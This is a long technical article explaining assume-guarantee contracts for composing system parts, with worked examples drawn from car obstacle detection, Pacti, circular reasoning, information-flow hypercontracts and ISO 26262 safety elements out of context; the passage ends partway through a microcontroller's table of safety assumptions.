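To check their categories, Lewis and colleagues asked people to rate how important it is to share each kind of information. They received 31 responses, 15 of them from people they had interviewed, so the check was not very independent. Most ratings fell between important and very important. The ratings disagreed most clearly with the interviews about logs and measurements from the running system. These drew the most "not important" ratings, although their absence had figured in 20 of the mismatches. Lewis and colleagues suggested this was because very few respondents worked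 in operations.

Such measurements matter more for a learned component than they did for Aesop. When two event loops compete, developers notice because the program stops responding. According to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), systems with learned components fail by making wrong decisions without crashing or logging an error. The paper also cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or only custom-built ones.

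People are also less likely to look for an assumption that fails silently. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, interviewed 22 machine learning practitioners and found that they mostly examined assumptions after a surprise. One technical lead's team took certain things about its data for granted until a model did much better than expected, and then asked whether the data contained the answer. A false assumption that produced ordinary-looking results would not have prompted that question.

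In interviews with 22 practitioners, some assumptions seemed too basic to mention. One developer took it for granted that numbers can model human behaviour, since otherwise there would be no work to do. When people did write assumptions down, they often did so informally, and they rarely updated the documents after acting on them. A technical lead described rewriting assumptions into short, clear statements and later forgetting what they had meant. The interviewees had considerable experience and had volunteered for a study about assumptions, so other practitioners may well be less careful.

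Lewis and colleagues proposed replacing informal notes with machine-readable descriptions. A tool could then use a chi-square test to compare the recorded distribution of the training data with the data arriving in use, and warn when they differ. This would provide the automatic comparison that the 2009 article reported as missing, at least for properties that somebody has thought to record and can express as numbers.

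### Assumptions in published proofs

Researchers who prove that a system is safe have more reason than most people to state their assumptions, because their proofs depend on them. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) catalogues the assumptions in research on cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment such as cars and robots.

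A proof of this kind is about a mathematical model m of the system, together with material x prepared in advance, such as training data. What people want to know about is the real system w in its real environment e. Li and colleagues describe an assumption A as the bridge between the two:

(Ĝ holds for m and x) and (A holds for w, e, m and x) ⇒ (G holds for w and e)

Ĝ is the guarantee proved on paper, and G is the guarantee for the real system. If A is false, the proof is still correct, but it no longer supports any claim about the car or robot. One example of A is the assumption that the data the system receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data.

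The corpus contains 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checking systems while they run. Li and colleagues used grounded-theory coding, a method in which researchers develop their categories from the texts instead of fixing them beforehand. They marked every passage that stated or implied an assumption or a guarantee, gave each passage one or more labels, and then grouped the labels for assumptions into four broad categories. They identified 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

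Of the labels given to assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as the form of the equations or how closely they match the real machine, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Assumptions about sensing can be precise. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay (2021), which requires that no more than k of any m consecutive measurements go missing.

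Assumptions about neural networks were rare. Li and colleagues labelled limits on a network's behaviour separately from assumptions about its architecture, and each accounted for less than 6% of the total. Most papers with a network treated it as a general mathematical function, without conditions specific to networks. A reader then can't tell which properties of the network the guarantee depends on, or whether anyone examined them.

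The rarity is partly due to how the assumptions were classified. Li and colleagues warn that their broad modelling category may include some assumptions about networks and perception, and that researchers may have left out conditions they knew because of page limits. They also searched for papers with explicit guarantees, which probably excluded much work on perception. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 104 papers used a neural network.

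The few explicit assumptions about networks mostly describe properties fixed in training, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. An integrator could use such a bound to show that a little sensor noise will not change a detector's output much, but cannot determine from the bound in what light, weather or traffic that output is correct.

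## How do the contracts of two parts combine into the contract of the whole?

An integrator who has a contract for each of two parts must work out what the connected pair needs from its surroundings and what it delivers. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, gave formulas for calculating both. They developed them in SPEEDS, a European project, for industries such as cars and aircraft, where separate firms design parts of one system at the same time. Later researchers have kept the main definitions. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the formulas have their intended meaning. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary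 Partitions*, apply the same formulas to a simulated network of tanks.

### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is a complete record of the values of all the variables in a system. For the car with the detector and the planner, four variables are enough: whether it is daylight, the distance D at which the detector reports the obstacle, the grip μ, and whether the car stops in time. Two possible behaviours are "daylight, D = 65 m, μ = 0.7, the car stops" and "night, D = 20 m, μ = 0.7, the car does not stop".

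The theory represents both conditions and components as sets of behaviours. The condition D ≥ 60 m is the set of all behaviours in which D is at least 60 m. A component is the set of behaviours that it allows. Connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow, so the connected pair is the intersection (∩) of the two sets. The theory doesn't depend on what the variables stand for, so the same formulas work for numbers in a program, delays or road surfaces.

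A contract is a pair (A, G) of such sets. Any surroundings whose behaviours all lie in A count as an environment for the contract. A component M is an implementation of the contract if it stays within G whenever A holds:

M ∩ A ⊆ G

The sign ⊆ means the set on the left lies inside the one on the right. The detector implements its contract if D is at least 60 m in every daylight behaviour it allows, regardless of what it does at night.

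Because of this freedom, different contracts can have the same meaning. "Assume daylight, guarantee D ≥ 60 m" has the same environments and implementations as "assume daylight, guarantee that D ≥ 60 m or that it is night". To get a single standard form, Benveniste and his co-authors replace G with the largest set that keeps the contract's meaning the same, which is "G or not A", written G ∪ ¬A. This step is called saturation.

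Saturation matters when an integrator compares two contracts. Suppose another supplier offers a detector that needs no daylight and reports obstacles at 60 m by day and 40 m at night. Any car designed for the first detector can use the new one. But a night report at 40 m does not satisfy D ≥ 60 m, so comparing the guarantees directly would wrongly reject the new detector. The old detector's saturated guarantee, "D ≥ 60 m or it is night", allows that report.

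If both contracts are saturated, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. That is, the new contract must accept every environment the old one accepted and permit no additional behaviour. The new detector's contract meets both conditions. Incer and colleagues note that composition preserves refinement, so if the integrator replaces one part's contract with a refinement, the new contract of the whole refines the old one. The integrator can therefore fit the new detector without recalculating the rest of the car.

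### The formula for a pair

For two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the composition is the contract (A, G) with

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Each part meets its own guarantee, so the pair delivers both. The first half of the assumption, A₁ ∩ A₂, requires the outside world to satisfy both parts' assumptions, as one would expect if the parts never interacted.

The second half, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), contains every behaviour in which at least one part breaks its own contract. These behaviours count as acceptable because parts that meet their contracts never produce them, so the outside world need not prevent them. This is how a guarantee of one part discharges an assumption of the other. If A₂ can fail only when the first part breaks G₁, every such failure falls into the second half, and the outside world need not prevent it. If A₂ can also fail while both parts keep their guarantees,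 the outside world must prevent those failures.

The formula follows from three requirements, which Incer and colleagues trace to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport:

- an implementation of the first contract, connected to an implementation of the second, must implement the composition;
- an implementation of the first contract, together with any environment of the composition, must be an acceptable environment for the second;
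- the same must hold with the two parts exchanged.

The composition is the smallest contract that meets all three, meaning that it refines every other contract that does. Kanno and colleagues describe it as the strongest contract that the assembled system satisfies.

### Composing the detector and the planner

In the first example, the planner's contract contained no condition on grip. Its engineers did know their own delay and their own braking formula. They could therefore have written an assumption that relates the sighting distance to the grip, even though they did not know which detector the integrator would buy. At 20 m/s the car needs about 10 + 20.4/μ metres to stop, which gives these contracts:

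| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight | D ≥ 60 m |
| Planner | D ≥ 10 + 20.4/μ | The car stops in time |
| The pair | Daylight and μ ≥ 0.41 | The car stops in time |

The last row comes from applying the composition formula and then eliminating D. D is a signal between the two parts that nobody outside the car sets or sees, so it should not appear in the contract of the pair. When Benveniste and colleagues eliminate such a variable, they require the assumption to be sufficient for every value the variable might take, and they keep in the guarantee each outcome that is possible for some value.

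In daylight, a value of D below 60 m would violate the detector's contract, so the formula already accepts those behaviours. The planner's assumption has to hold for every D of 60 m or more. It is hardest to meet at exactly 60 m, where it becomes 60 ≥ 10 + 20.4/μ, or μ ≥ 0.41. At night the detector guarantees nothing and D might be too short for any road, so daylight remains an assumption.

The combined contract no longer assumes a sighting distance, because the detector guarantees it. It still assumes grip, which must come from the environment because no part of the car provides it. Combining the contracts also gives the figure of 0.41, which neither supplier could have worked out alone, from two clauses that the suppliers could have written independently.

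### Parts that do not fit

If the detector's range were only 10 m, no amount of grip would help, because the car covers 10 m before the brakes act. No environment could then satisfy the pair's assumption. Benveniste and colleagues call components incompatible when every environment violates an assumption of at least one of them.

Their exact definition depends on who controls each variable. The detector controls D, and the outside world controls light and grip. Two contracts are compatible if, for every sequence of values that the parts could produce on the variables they control, some behaviour satisfies the combined assumption. A contract is inconsistent if its guarantee restricts a variable that the environment controls, so the planner's supplier may assume a dry road but may not guarantee one.

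Compatibility is a weak test. With a range of 20 m, the formula gives a minimum grip μ of about 2.04, far more than ordinary road tyres provide. The two contracts are still compatible because neither limits how large μ can be. The integrator has to add that limit or notice that the value is unrealistic.

### Several contracts for one part

One part often has several contracts, because different teams specify its function, its timing or its behaviour after a fault. Benveniste and colleagues illustrate this with a system made up of a control unit and a monitoring unit, with two input signals, a and b, and one output, y. The contract for normal operation assumes that the control unit has no fault, and guarantees that y is on exactly when a and b are both on. The contract for emergencies assumes that the monitoring unit has no fault, and guarantees that y is never on while a is off.

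The conjunction of two saturated contracts is (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂). Here it assumes that at least one of the units is working, and each guarantee holds under its own condition. If the control unit fails, the system must still keep y off whenever a is off. (The printed definition by Kastenbaum and his co-authors has union and intersection the wrong way round, but the code they checked is right.)

Incer and colleagues also describe merging, which produces a contract that guarantees something only when the assumptions of both original contracts hold. Merging suits a chip whose function and power consumption matter at the same time. It would be a bad choice for the system with the monitor, because the merged contract would guarantee nothing once the control unit had failed, which is when the monitoring unit is needed.

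The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose that two parts each have one contract for function and one for timing. One team composes the two functional contracts, composes the two timing contracts, and then conjoins the results. Another team first conjoins each part's contracts and then composes the parts. Both get the same guarantee, but the first team may get a stricter assumption. As long as the parts keep their guarantees, the first team's assumption holds only if both functional assumptions or both timing assumptions hold. The second team's also holds if one part's functional assumption and the other's timing assumption hold. Incer and his co-authors prove that the second order gives a contract at least as strong as the first. For merging, too, they recommend combining each part's contracts before composing the parts.

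### Specifying a missing part

Integrators often have most of a system and want to know what the remaining part must do. The quotient answers this. For a target contract (A, G) and an existing part with contract (A′, G′), the missing part has the contract

assumption: A ∩ G′

guarantee: (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)

The missing part may rely on the target's assumptions and the existing part's guarantees. It must ensure the target's guarantee and the existing part's assumptions. The term after the union sign only saturates the contract. According to Incer and colleagues, this is the least demanding contract whose composition with the existing part refines the target.

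Suppose the integrator already has the planner and wants the car to stop in time on any road with a grip of 0.3 or more. The quotient then requires a detector that reports obstacles at 10 + 20.4/0.3, or about 78 m. The integrator can put this figure in an order to a supplier, who does not need to know anything about the planner.

### Pacti

These formulas are short, but the results grow quickly when a program applies them repeatedly. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) presents an open-source tool that keeps the results manageable. Every contract in Pacti is a list of requirements. Its assumptions may mention only the part's declared inputs, and its guarantees only the declared inputs and outputs. To keep to this form, Pacti may err on the safe side, returning a contract for the whole that is slightly weaker than the exact composition, or a contract for a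 missing part that is slightly stricter than the exact quotient. In the 2023 version, all requirements had to be linear inequalities.

In a small example, one buffer feeds another. The first assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. The second assumes that o is at most 1 and guarantees that its own output is at most o. The first buffer's guarantee ensures the second's assumption only if i is at most 1, so Pacti returns i ≤ 1 as the pair's assumption.

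The main case study for the quotient is a self-driving car that should stop at a crosswalk only for a pedestrian. A learned detector classifies what is at the crosswalk as a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and a separate controller handles each class. Incer and colleagues had contracts for the whole car and for the controllers, and wanted one for the detector. The main variable in the detector's contract is the true positive rate TP, the share of pedestrians that the detector classifies as pedestrians.

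For the case with a pedestrian, the controller's contract assumes TP ≥ 0.6. It guarantees that the car meets its safety rule with a probability of at least 1.58 × TP − 0.622. The contract for the car requires a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk and lies between 1 and 10. Pacti calculated that the detector must satisfy

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and TP ≥ 0.6

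At d = 1 the detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians. Beyond a distance of about 6.7, only the second condition matters. At d = 10, for example, the car's contract requires no minimum probability, but the detector must still reach 0.6. This is because the researchers calculated the controller's guarantee only for a sampled range of detection rates, and its contract assumes that the rate stays within that range. A rate below 0.6 might also be safe, but it falls outside the range they analysed.

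The researchers suggest checking a detector against this contract by measuring its rates on a test set. Each rate is an average over the test images. The contract has no variable for light or weather, so a detector could pass with 96% overall but recognise a much smaller share of pedestrians at dusk.

Pacti can also detect an overflow before anyone runs the system. In another case study, one adder in a digital circuit passes its result to a second adder as a number with three binary digits before the point. Pacti reported that the first adder's guarantees did not satisfy the second's assumptions. The largest inputs add up to 11.625, which needs four digits before the point. Horizontal bias on Ariane 5 also outgrew the space reserved for it, but the adders' contracts include the size of the number as a variable, so Pacti could compare it with the possible inputs.

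Calculating with contracts loses some precision. For a digital filter with three coefficients, Pacti gave a maximum error of 0.769, about 12% higher than the 0.688 found by trying every combination of inputs. The estimate is too high because each part's contract allows for that part's worst case, and these worst cases may never occur together. However, calculating with contracts requires far less computation than trying every combination.

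### Contracts about time

Linear inequalities do not represent time, so they cannot express that a car must start from a safe distance, never exceed a certain speed, or keep making progress. Temporal logic can express these requirements, and *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to a part of it called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1). Each GR(1) condition describes what holds at the start, at all times, or infinitely often.

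Older tools for temporal contracts could check a decomposition that a designer supplied. As far as Narter and colleagues knew, none could calculate the contract of a connected system, or of a missing part, over its external variables. The difficulty was eliminating internal variables such as D. In the car example this took one line of algebra, but in GR(1) the exact result may be impossible to express.

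Suppose that p is an internal signal and s an external one, and that the system requires p and s to be on together infinitely often if p comes on infinitely often. To ensure this for every possible p, s must eventually come on and stay on forever. If s kept going off, p might come on only while s was off, and the two would never be on together. GR(1) can express that a condition holds infinitely often, but not that it holds forever from some point on.

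The new procedures therefore look for an answer within GR(1) that is safe but perhaps not exact. They treat the three kinds of condition separately and examine each over a limited number of time steps, so a standard solver can handle the resulting finite problem. In a composition, the calculated assumption may be stricter than necessary, and the guarantee may be weaker than necessary.

The case study is an emergency braking system whose supervisor sends speed commands to the vehicle. The supervisor treats an obstacle within 10 m as urgent, one between 10 and 15 m as a warning, and anything further away as clear. The vehicle assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 m/s. When Narter and co-authors composed the two contracts, the tool produced a condition that was in neither contract, that the obstacle must be at least 20 m away whenever the situation is clear. Between 15 and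 20 m, the supervisor may command less than 2 m/s, which the vehicle does not accept.

This condition is the weakest one under which the two parts fit together, but it would be hard to meet on a real road. Everything beyond 15 m counts as clear, so the condition means that no obstacle may ever be between 15 and 20 m away. The system predicts that a car now 20 m from a stationary obstacle will be between 15.5 and 18.5 m from it one second later, inside the forbidden range. An integrator would do better to change the supervisor or the vehicle than to accept this assumption. Most of the numbers in the example are illustrative, but the tool found a conflict that is not visible in either contract alone.

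Calculating this system's contract and a quotient for the supervisor took a median of 0.93 seconds. But in one family of tests with on/off variables, the time rose from 0.06 seconds for two eliminated variables to 27 seconds for six and more than ten minutes for eight. The researchers also compared their results with exact answers on thousands of small random problems and found no unsafe results. Excluding trivial cases, the procedure used for assumptions was exact in 35.3% of problems, and the one used for guarantees in 78.6%. Assumptions calculated this way may therefore often be stricter than necessary, although random formulas are weak evidence of how often this would happen with contracts that engineers write.

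### Variables that nobody listed

All these operations work only on listed variables, but a contract also covers every value of the variables it omits. The set "daylight" contains behaviours with every possible value of every other variable, so the detector's contract requires the detector to work in daylight with or without shadows, and with a clean or dirty lens. If the detector responds to shadows, it does not implement its contract. Composition cannot reveal this because it assumes, without checking, that each part implements its contract. The 2023 version of Pacti had no function for checking a component against its contract.

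Road grip was an easier case, because μ appears in the planner's formula. The integrator could have checked whether the pair, with the planner's original contract, refines the contract "in daylight, the car stops in time". The check would have failed, with a road of grip 0.3 as a counterexample.

No formula includes shadows, so once the integrator has added the grip clause, the same check succeeds even though the detector still misses the stalled car under a thick cloud. If someone suspected that shadows mattered, they would only need to add one variable, and composition would carry "the obstacle casts a shadow" into the contract of the whole car, just as it carries daylight.

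## When may two parts rely on each other's guarantees?

So far the planner has relied on the detector, but not the reverse. In many systems, parts rely on each other. Suppose the camera's images blur when the car exceeds 20 m/s. The detector then reports obstacles at 60 m only if the planner keeps the car below that speed, and the planner chooses a safe speed only if the detector's reports are correct. Each part is correct if the other one is. Concluding from this that both are correct is circular, and whether the argument holds depends on what the parts guarantee.

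### Two programs that copy each other

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the argument both failing and succeeding with the same two programs. The variables c and d both start at 0. One program controls c and repeatedly copies d into it, and the other controls d and repeatedly copies c into it.

Suppose each program guarantees that its variable will eventually equal 1 if the other program's variable eventually does. Both programs satisfy this guarantee, since each would copy a 1 from the other's variable. But neither ever has a 1 to copy, so both variables stay at 0 forever.

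Now suppose each program guarantees that its variable will always equal 0 if the other variable always does. This time the circular argument works for any two programs with these contracts. For the argument to fail, one program would have to change its variable first, and it would then violate its guarantee while the other program was still meeting its own.

The composition formula from the previous section treats the two examples alike because it does not account for the order of steps within a behaviour. In both examples, it requires the outside world to rule out the case in which both promises fail.

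### Safety, liveness and the induction

"Always 0" is a safety property, which here means that any violation happens at a particular moment. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen at some point. Abadi and Lamport call violations of liveness properties "sins of omission" because they don't occur at any particular moment.

For safety properties, the circular argument can be turned into a proof by induction. This requires contracts under which each part's guarantee holds through step n + 1 if the other part's guarantee has held through step n. Neither guarantee has failed before the first step, so both must hold in step 1. If both have held through step n, the contracts require both to hold through step n + 1. So neither guarantee fails at any step, and a safety property that fails at no step holds for ever.

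The same induction applies to "eventually 1" but doesn't prove that the variable ever becomes 1. It shows only that no finite number of steps violates the guarantee, which is true even if the variable stays at 0 forever.

Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" guarantee into a safety property. If each program guarantees that its variable will reach 1 by step 10, that guarantee can only fail at step 10. After step 9, neither program has broken its guarantee, so each must set its own variable to 1 at step 10, whatever it has received from the other. The two copying programs still never reach 1, so they now violate their contracts, and the integrator would find the problem when checking each program separately.

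In the car, both promises are safety properties: the speed never exceeds 20 m/s, and no obstacle within 60 m goes unreported. The circular argument works by induction if both promises hold at the start and each part's next step depends only on the other's earlier steps. If each part needs the other's current output to calculate its own, the induction fails because neither promise can be established first.

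### The rule and its side condition

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, gave a general rule. Part 1 guarantees M₁ if E₁ holds, part 2 guarantees M₂ if E₂ holds, and E is an assumption about the world outside the pair. The integrator must show that

E and M₂ ⇒ E₁

E and M₁ ⇒ E₂

The connected parts then guarantee both M₁ and M₂ whenever E holds. The main side condition is that E, E₁ and E₂ are safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness, but neither part may assume the other's liveness. This condition excludes the two programs that wait for a 1. A programmer would have to repair them by making one of them set its variable to 1 without waiting.

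In 1993 Abadi and Lamport wrote contracts as plain implications, "if E then M", where E is the assumption about a part's surroundings and M is the part's guarantee. This form allows a part to break its guarantee first, as long as the surroundings break the assumption later. In a later paper, Abadi and Lamport required the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption, which simplified the theory. The stricter form excludes no part that anyone could build, because a part could take advantage of the looser form only by predicting what its surroundings will do.

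The idea had developed over more than a decade. The first theorem of this kind known to Abadi and Lamport appeared in Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), which describes each process in a network by a pair of assertions similar to a precondition and a postcondition. The processes communicate only through messages. Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee method of 1983 covers programs that share memory. It specifies which changes by others each program can tolerate and which changes it may make itself. Amir Pnueli brought in temporal logic in the mid-1980s. His rule could handle liveness, but using it required an explicit induction.

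Such a proof can also reveal an assumption that nobody had written down. Abadi and Lamport tried to show that two queues with room for N items each, joined by a channel, act as one queue with room for 2N + 1. The obvious way to state this in their notation was false, because the short queues' contracts allowed two parts to change their outputs at the same instant and the long queue's contract did not. They had to add the assumption that two parts never change their outputs simultaneously.

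A sound rule may still be unable to prove some true properties. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* reports that this is the case for several rules used successfully on large systems, and that the properties they cannot prove are typically liveness properties. Researchers are still extending the rules to new kinds of system. For example, *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) adapts a circular rule to models in which the probabilities of some steps are unknown parameters.

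### Finding the proof part by part

In practice, the hard step in the induction is often finding an inductive invariant, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every step and implies the desired property. For a large system, this formula can be very long. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) splits the system into parts, gives each part a contract and searches for a smaller invariant for each. Together, the smaller invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

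They tested this on Two Phase Commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree whether to carry out a transaction. Each database tells a manager when it is prepared, and the manager then tells all of them to commit or abort. No database may commit if another aborts.

The proof does not need a circular rule, even though messages travel in both directions. The manager guarantees that it commits only after every database has reported that it is prepared, and that it never orders both a commit and an abort. This guarantee assumes nothing about the databases. The network's contract relies on the manager's, and the databases' contract relies on the network's. Dardik and Kang leave circular rules for future work. Their example suggests that an integrator should first check whether the guarantees depend on each other, since two parts can send data to each other without each relying on the other's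 guarantees.

The gain in speed was small. Endive, an existing search tool, took 34.82 seconds on the whole protocol and 30.43 seconds on the slowest of the three parts. The split therefore saves about four seconds if the searches run at the same time, but running them one after another takes 52 seconds, which is longer than searching the whole protocol.

The second test was a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol and on two of its three parts, so the researchers wrote the invariants for those two parts by hand. The proofs for the parts took 372 steps in total, compared with 1,686 for the whole protocol. In both tests, however, Dardik and Kang chose the parts and wrote the contracts that link them by hand, and the times do not include this work.

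### Secrets that leak only after connection

The contracts discussed so far constrain each behaviour separately, so they can't express some important requirements. Take a part with a secret input bit and a public output bit. It leaks nothing if it always outputs 0 or always outputs 1. A guarantee that accepts both versions of the part must allow all four combinations of secret and output, so it also accepts a part that copies the secret to the output.

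Whether a part leaks therefore depends on its whole set of behaviours. Computer scientists call a requirement on such a set a hyperproperty. One example is non-interference, the requirement that public outputs not depend on secret inputs. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) mentions mean response time and reliability as other attributes that involve several behaviours. The paper's example of a leak does not violate its formal definition of non-interference, which compares only behaviours with the same public inputs. Abadi and Lamport noted in 1993 that their contracts could restrict the average response time within one run, but not the average over all possible runs.

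In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that each leak nothing on their own can leak when connected. For example, part A receives a secret bit h and picks a random bit m, and part B picks a random bit n. They exchange m and n over a private wire. A then publishes whether h + m + n is odd or even, and B publishes whether m + n is odd or even.

Alone, A reveals nothing about the bits it receives, because m is random and hidden, and B reveals nothing about m, because n is random and hidden. But anyone who sees both results can work out h:

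| m | n | B publishes | A publishes if h = 0 | A publishes if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even | even | odd |
| 0 | 1 | odd | odd | even |
| 1 | 0 | odd | odd | even |
| 1 | 1 | even | even | odd |

If the two results agree, h is 0, and if they differ, h is 1.

Connecting parts only removes behaviours, which can't break an ordinary guarantee, because every remaining behaviour was already acceptable. But A's secrecy requires enough behaviours that, for every secret and every published result, some choice of m fits both. Once an observer also knows B's result, only one result from A is possible for each secret, so this condition fails.

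Replacing a part can cause the same problem. A programmer might read "m is 0 or 1" as permission to set m to 0 every time. This is a valid refinement under ordinary contract rules because it adds no behaviour. But A then publishes whether h + n is odd or even, and anyone who knows n can work out h.

In other cases secrecy survives the connection, but the proofs do not fit together. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) extends Hoare's triples from single runs to sets of runs. One of its examples is a program whose first half satisfies a weaker form of secrecy, which allows random choices like those of A and B, and whose second half satisfies strict non-interference. The logic's core rules cannot join the two proofs to show that the whole program satisfies the weaker form, because the second half's precondition is that all runs agree on the public values, and the first half does not guarantee this. The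 rules could join more precise triples, but someone would have to re-examine both halves to prove them.

### What hypercontracts add

A hypercontract pairs two sets of components, rather than the two sets of behaviours in an ordinary contract. One set contains the acceptable environments and the other the acceptable implementations, so a hypercontract can accept as implementations exactly the components that leak no information.

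Composition follows the same principle as for ordinary contracts, but the result covers every pairing of an acceptable first part with an acceptable second part. For A and B, this would include the pair that reveals h, so an integrator who checked the result against a secrecy requirement would find that the result fails it.

Incer and colleagues also use hypercontracts to specify a missing part. In their example, a system has a secret input S and a public input P, and for ordinary users its output may depend only on P. The designers already have two parts. One computes the correct function of P whenever S is 0, and the other does so whenever S is not 0. Otherwise, each may output anything, including the secret. The quotient leads to a third part that passes on the first part's output when S is 0 and the second part's output when it is not. This third part reads the secret and can be built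 without knowing the function, yet the complete system leaks nothing. A rule that forbade any part from using the secret would have excluded this design.

The theory becomes harder to calculate with as it becomes more general. Incer and colleagues give finite descriptions for hypercontracts in which removing behaviours from an acceptable component always leaves an acceptable one. Strict non-interference meets this condition. The weaker form does not, because fixing m at 0 removes behaviours from an acceptable component and makes it unacceptable. Even where the condition holds, the descriptions can grow quickly. If three largest acceptable components describe the target and four describe the existing part, describing the missing part may take up to 3⁴, or 81.

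*Information-Flow Interfaces* (Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues, 2020) presents a more specialised contract theory, designed for system-wide security. It lets separate teams implement the parts independently, which the suppliers of A and B could not safely do with ordinary contracts.

### When a part fails

All these arguments suppose that every part meets its contract. John Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2002) explains why this may be enough to show that a system is correct but not that it is safe in the ordinary sense of preventing harm. Correctness concerns what parts do when they work, but people who certify an aircraft also have to consider what happens when a part fails. In a circular arrangement, if one part violates its guarantee at step n, the other part's guarantee no longer applies from step n + 1 onwards.

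Rushby therefore proposed separate assumptions and guarantees for normal and abnormal conditions. A part should fail only in ways that the other parts' contracts allow for. He also required partitioning, which prevents a faulty part from overwriting the other parts' memory, for example, or disturbing them in any way except through its declared outputs. Partitioning alone would not have saved Ariane 5, because its guidance unit sent its diagnostic data through the proper channel.

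For the car, a contract for abnormal conditions might require the detector to send a fault signal within 0.1 s of losing the camera image, and the planner to slow down when it receives the signal. If mud covers the lens, the detector might not send a fault signal, because the camera still delivers an image. The engineers would need another contract for that case.

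## How can a supplier certify a part for a car it has never seen?

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for keeping people safe when electronics malfunction. Engineers who follow it judge whether a function of the whole vehicle is safe. But a chip maker may sell the same microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, to many customers, and often finishes it before they have designed their cars. The standard therefore lets a supplier develop a part for an assumed vehicle. The supplier must write down its assumptions, and the integrator must check them against the real vehicle.

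### From hazard to requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers assess an item, meaning one or more systems that together perform a vehicle function. They begin with a hazard analysis, listing the dangerous events that a malfunction of the item could cause. They rate each event by how severe the harm would be, how likely people are to be exposed to the situation, and how likely those people are to be able to control the outcome. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The engineers then set a safety goal for each event and derive hardware and software requirements from it. Functions that need no ASIL require only ordinary quality management.

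ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), the guideline in Part 10 of the standard, illustrates this with an airbag. One hazard is that the airbag deploys when it should not, so the safety goal is to deploy it only in a crash that requires it. Engineers could achieve this with two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits that must both close before the airbag deploys.

ISO 26262 is not a law, and a vehicle can be approved for the road without it. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, gives two reasons firms follow it anyway: German law makes carmakers pay for damage unless they can prove that they developed the product by state-of-the-art methods, and most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance with the standard.

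A chip maker cannot do a hazard analysis for a microcontroller alone, because a wrong output may be harmless in one vehicle function and deadly in another. ISO accepts this limit, stating that only an assessment of the item can establish that it is functionally safe. An assessment at a supplier's premises therefore has a limited scope and serves as input for the carmaker's assessment.

### Developing for an assumed vehicle

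Part 10 calls a part developed in this way a Safety Element out of Context (SEooC). The process has five steps:

1. The supplier assumes a vehicle function, its hazards and the design of the system around the part.
2. From these it derives safety requirements for the part, each with an ASIL.
3. It develops and tests the part as if a customer had set those requirements.
4. It writes a safety manual that contains the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use, which are the conditions the integrator must meet.
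5. The integrator derives the actual requirements from the real vehicle, compares them with the assumed ones, and checks every assumption of use.

The result is close to an assume-guarantee contract, with the assumptions of use as the assumption and the assumed safety requirements as the guarantee. ZVEI explains that the integrator can rely on these requirements only if all applicable assumptions of use hold.

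A certificate can cover the supplier's four steps. The certification firm exida confirmed that Freescale's documented development of its MPC5643L microcontroller met the applicable requirements for an SEooC at ASIL D. Freescale called a 2012 exida certificate for this chip family the first of its kind for any microcontroller. Such a certificate does not show whether a particular car meets the assumptions.

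If an assumption fails, the integrator can change the vehicle, change the part, or argue that the difference is harmless. Microchip, another chip maker, expects an integrator who argues this to show that an alternative works about as well, or that the assumption is irrelevant, for instance because the car does not use the chip module it concerns. Otherwise, the integrator must estimate how much the deviation raises the failure rate. An integrator who does none of this can no longer rely on Microchip's failure analysis.

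### The assumptions behind one microcontroller

STMicroelectronics' *STM8AF Series safety manual* (2020) covers a family of microcontrollers for cars. The company classifies them as off-the-shelf parts and qualifies them under another clause of ISO 26262, but the manual follows the SEooC structure. Its safety analysis depends on eight numbered assumptions:

| Code | Assumption |
|---|---|
| ASR1 | The system has safety goals no higher than ASIL B |
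| ASR2 | The system allows the chip a certain worst-case time to detect a failure and react |
| ASR3 | The product has a lifetime of up to 10 years |
| ASR4 | Safety functions do not use the debugging, beeper or wake-up modules |
| ASR5 | The application software does not mix safety functions with others |
| ASR6 | Safety functions do not depend on entering or leaving a low-power state |
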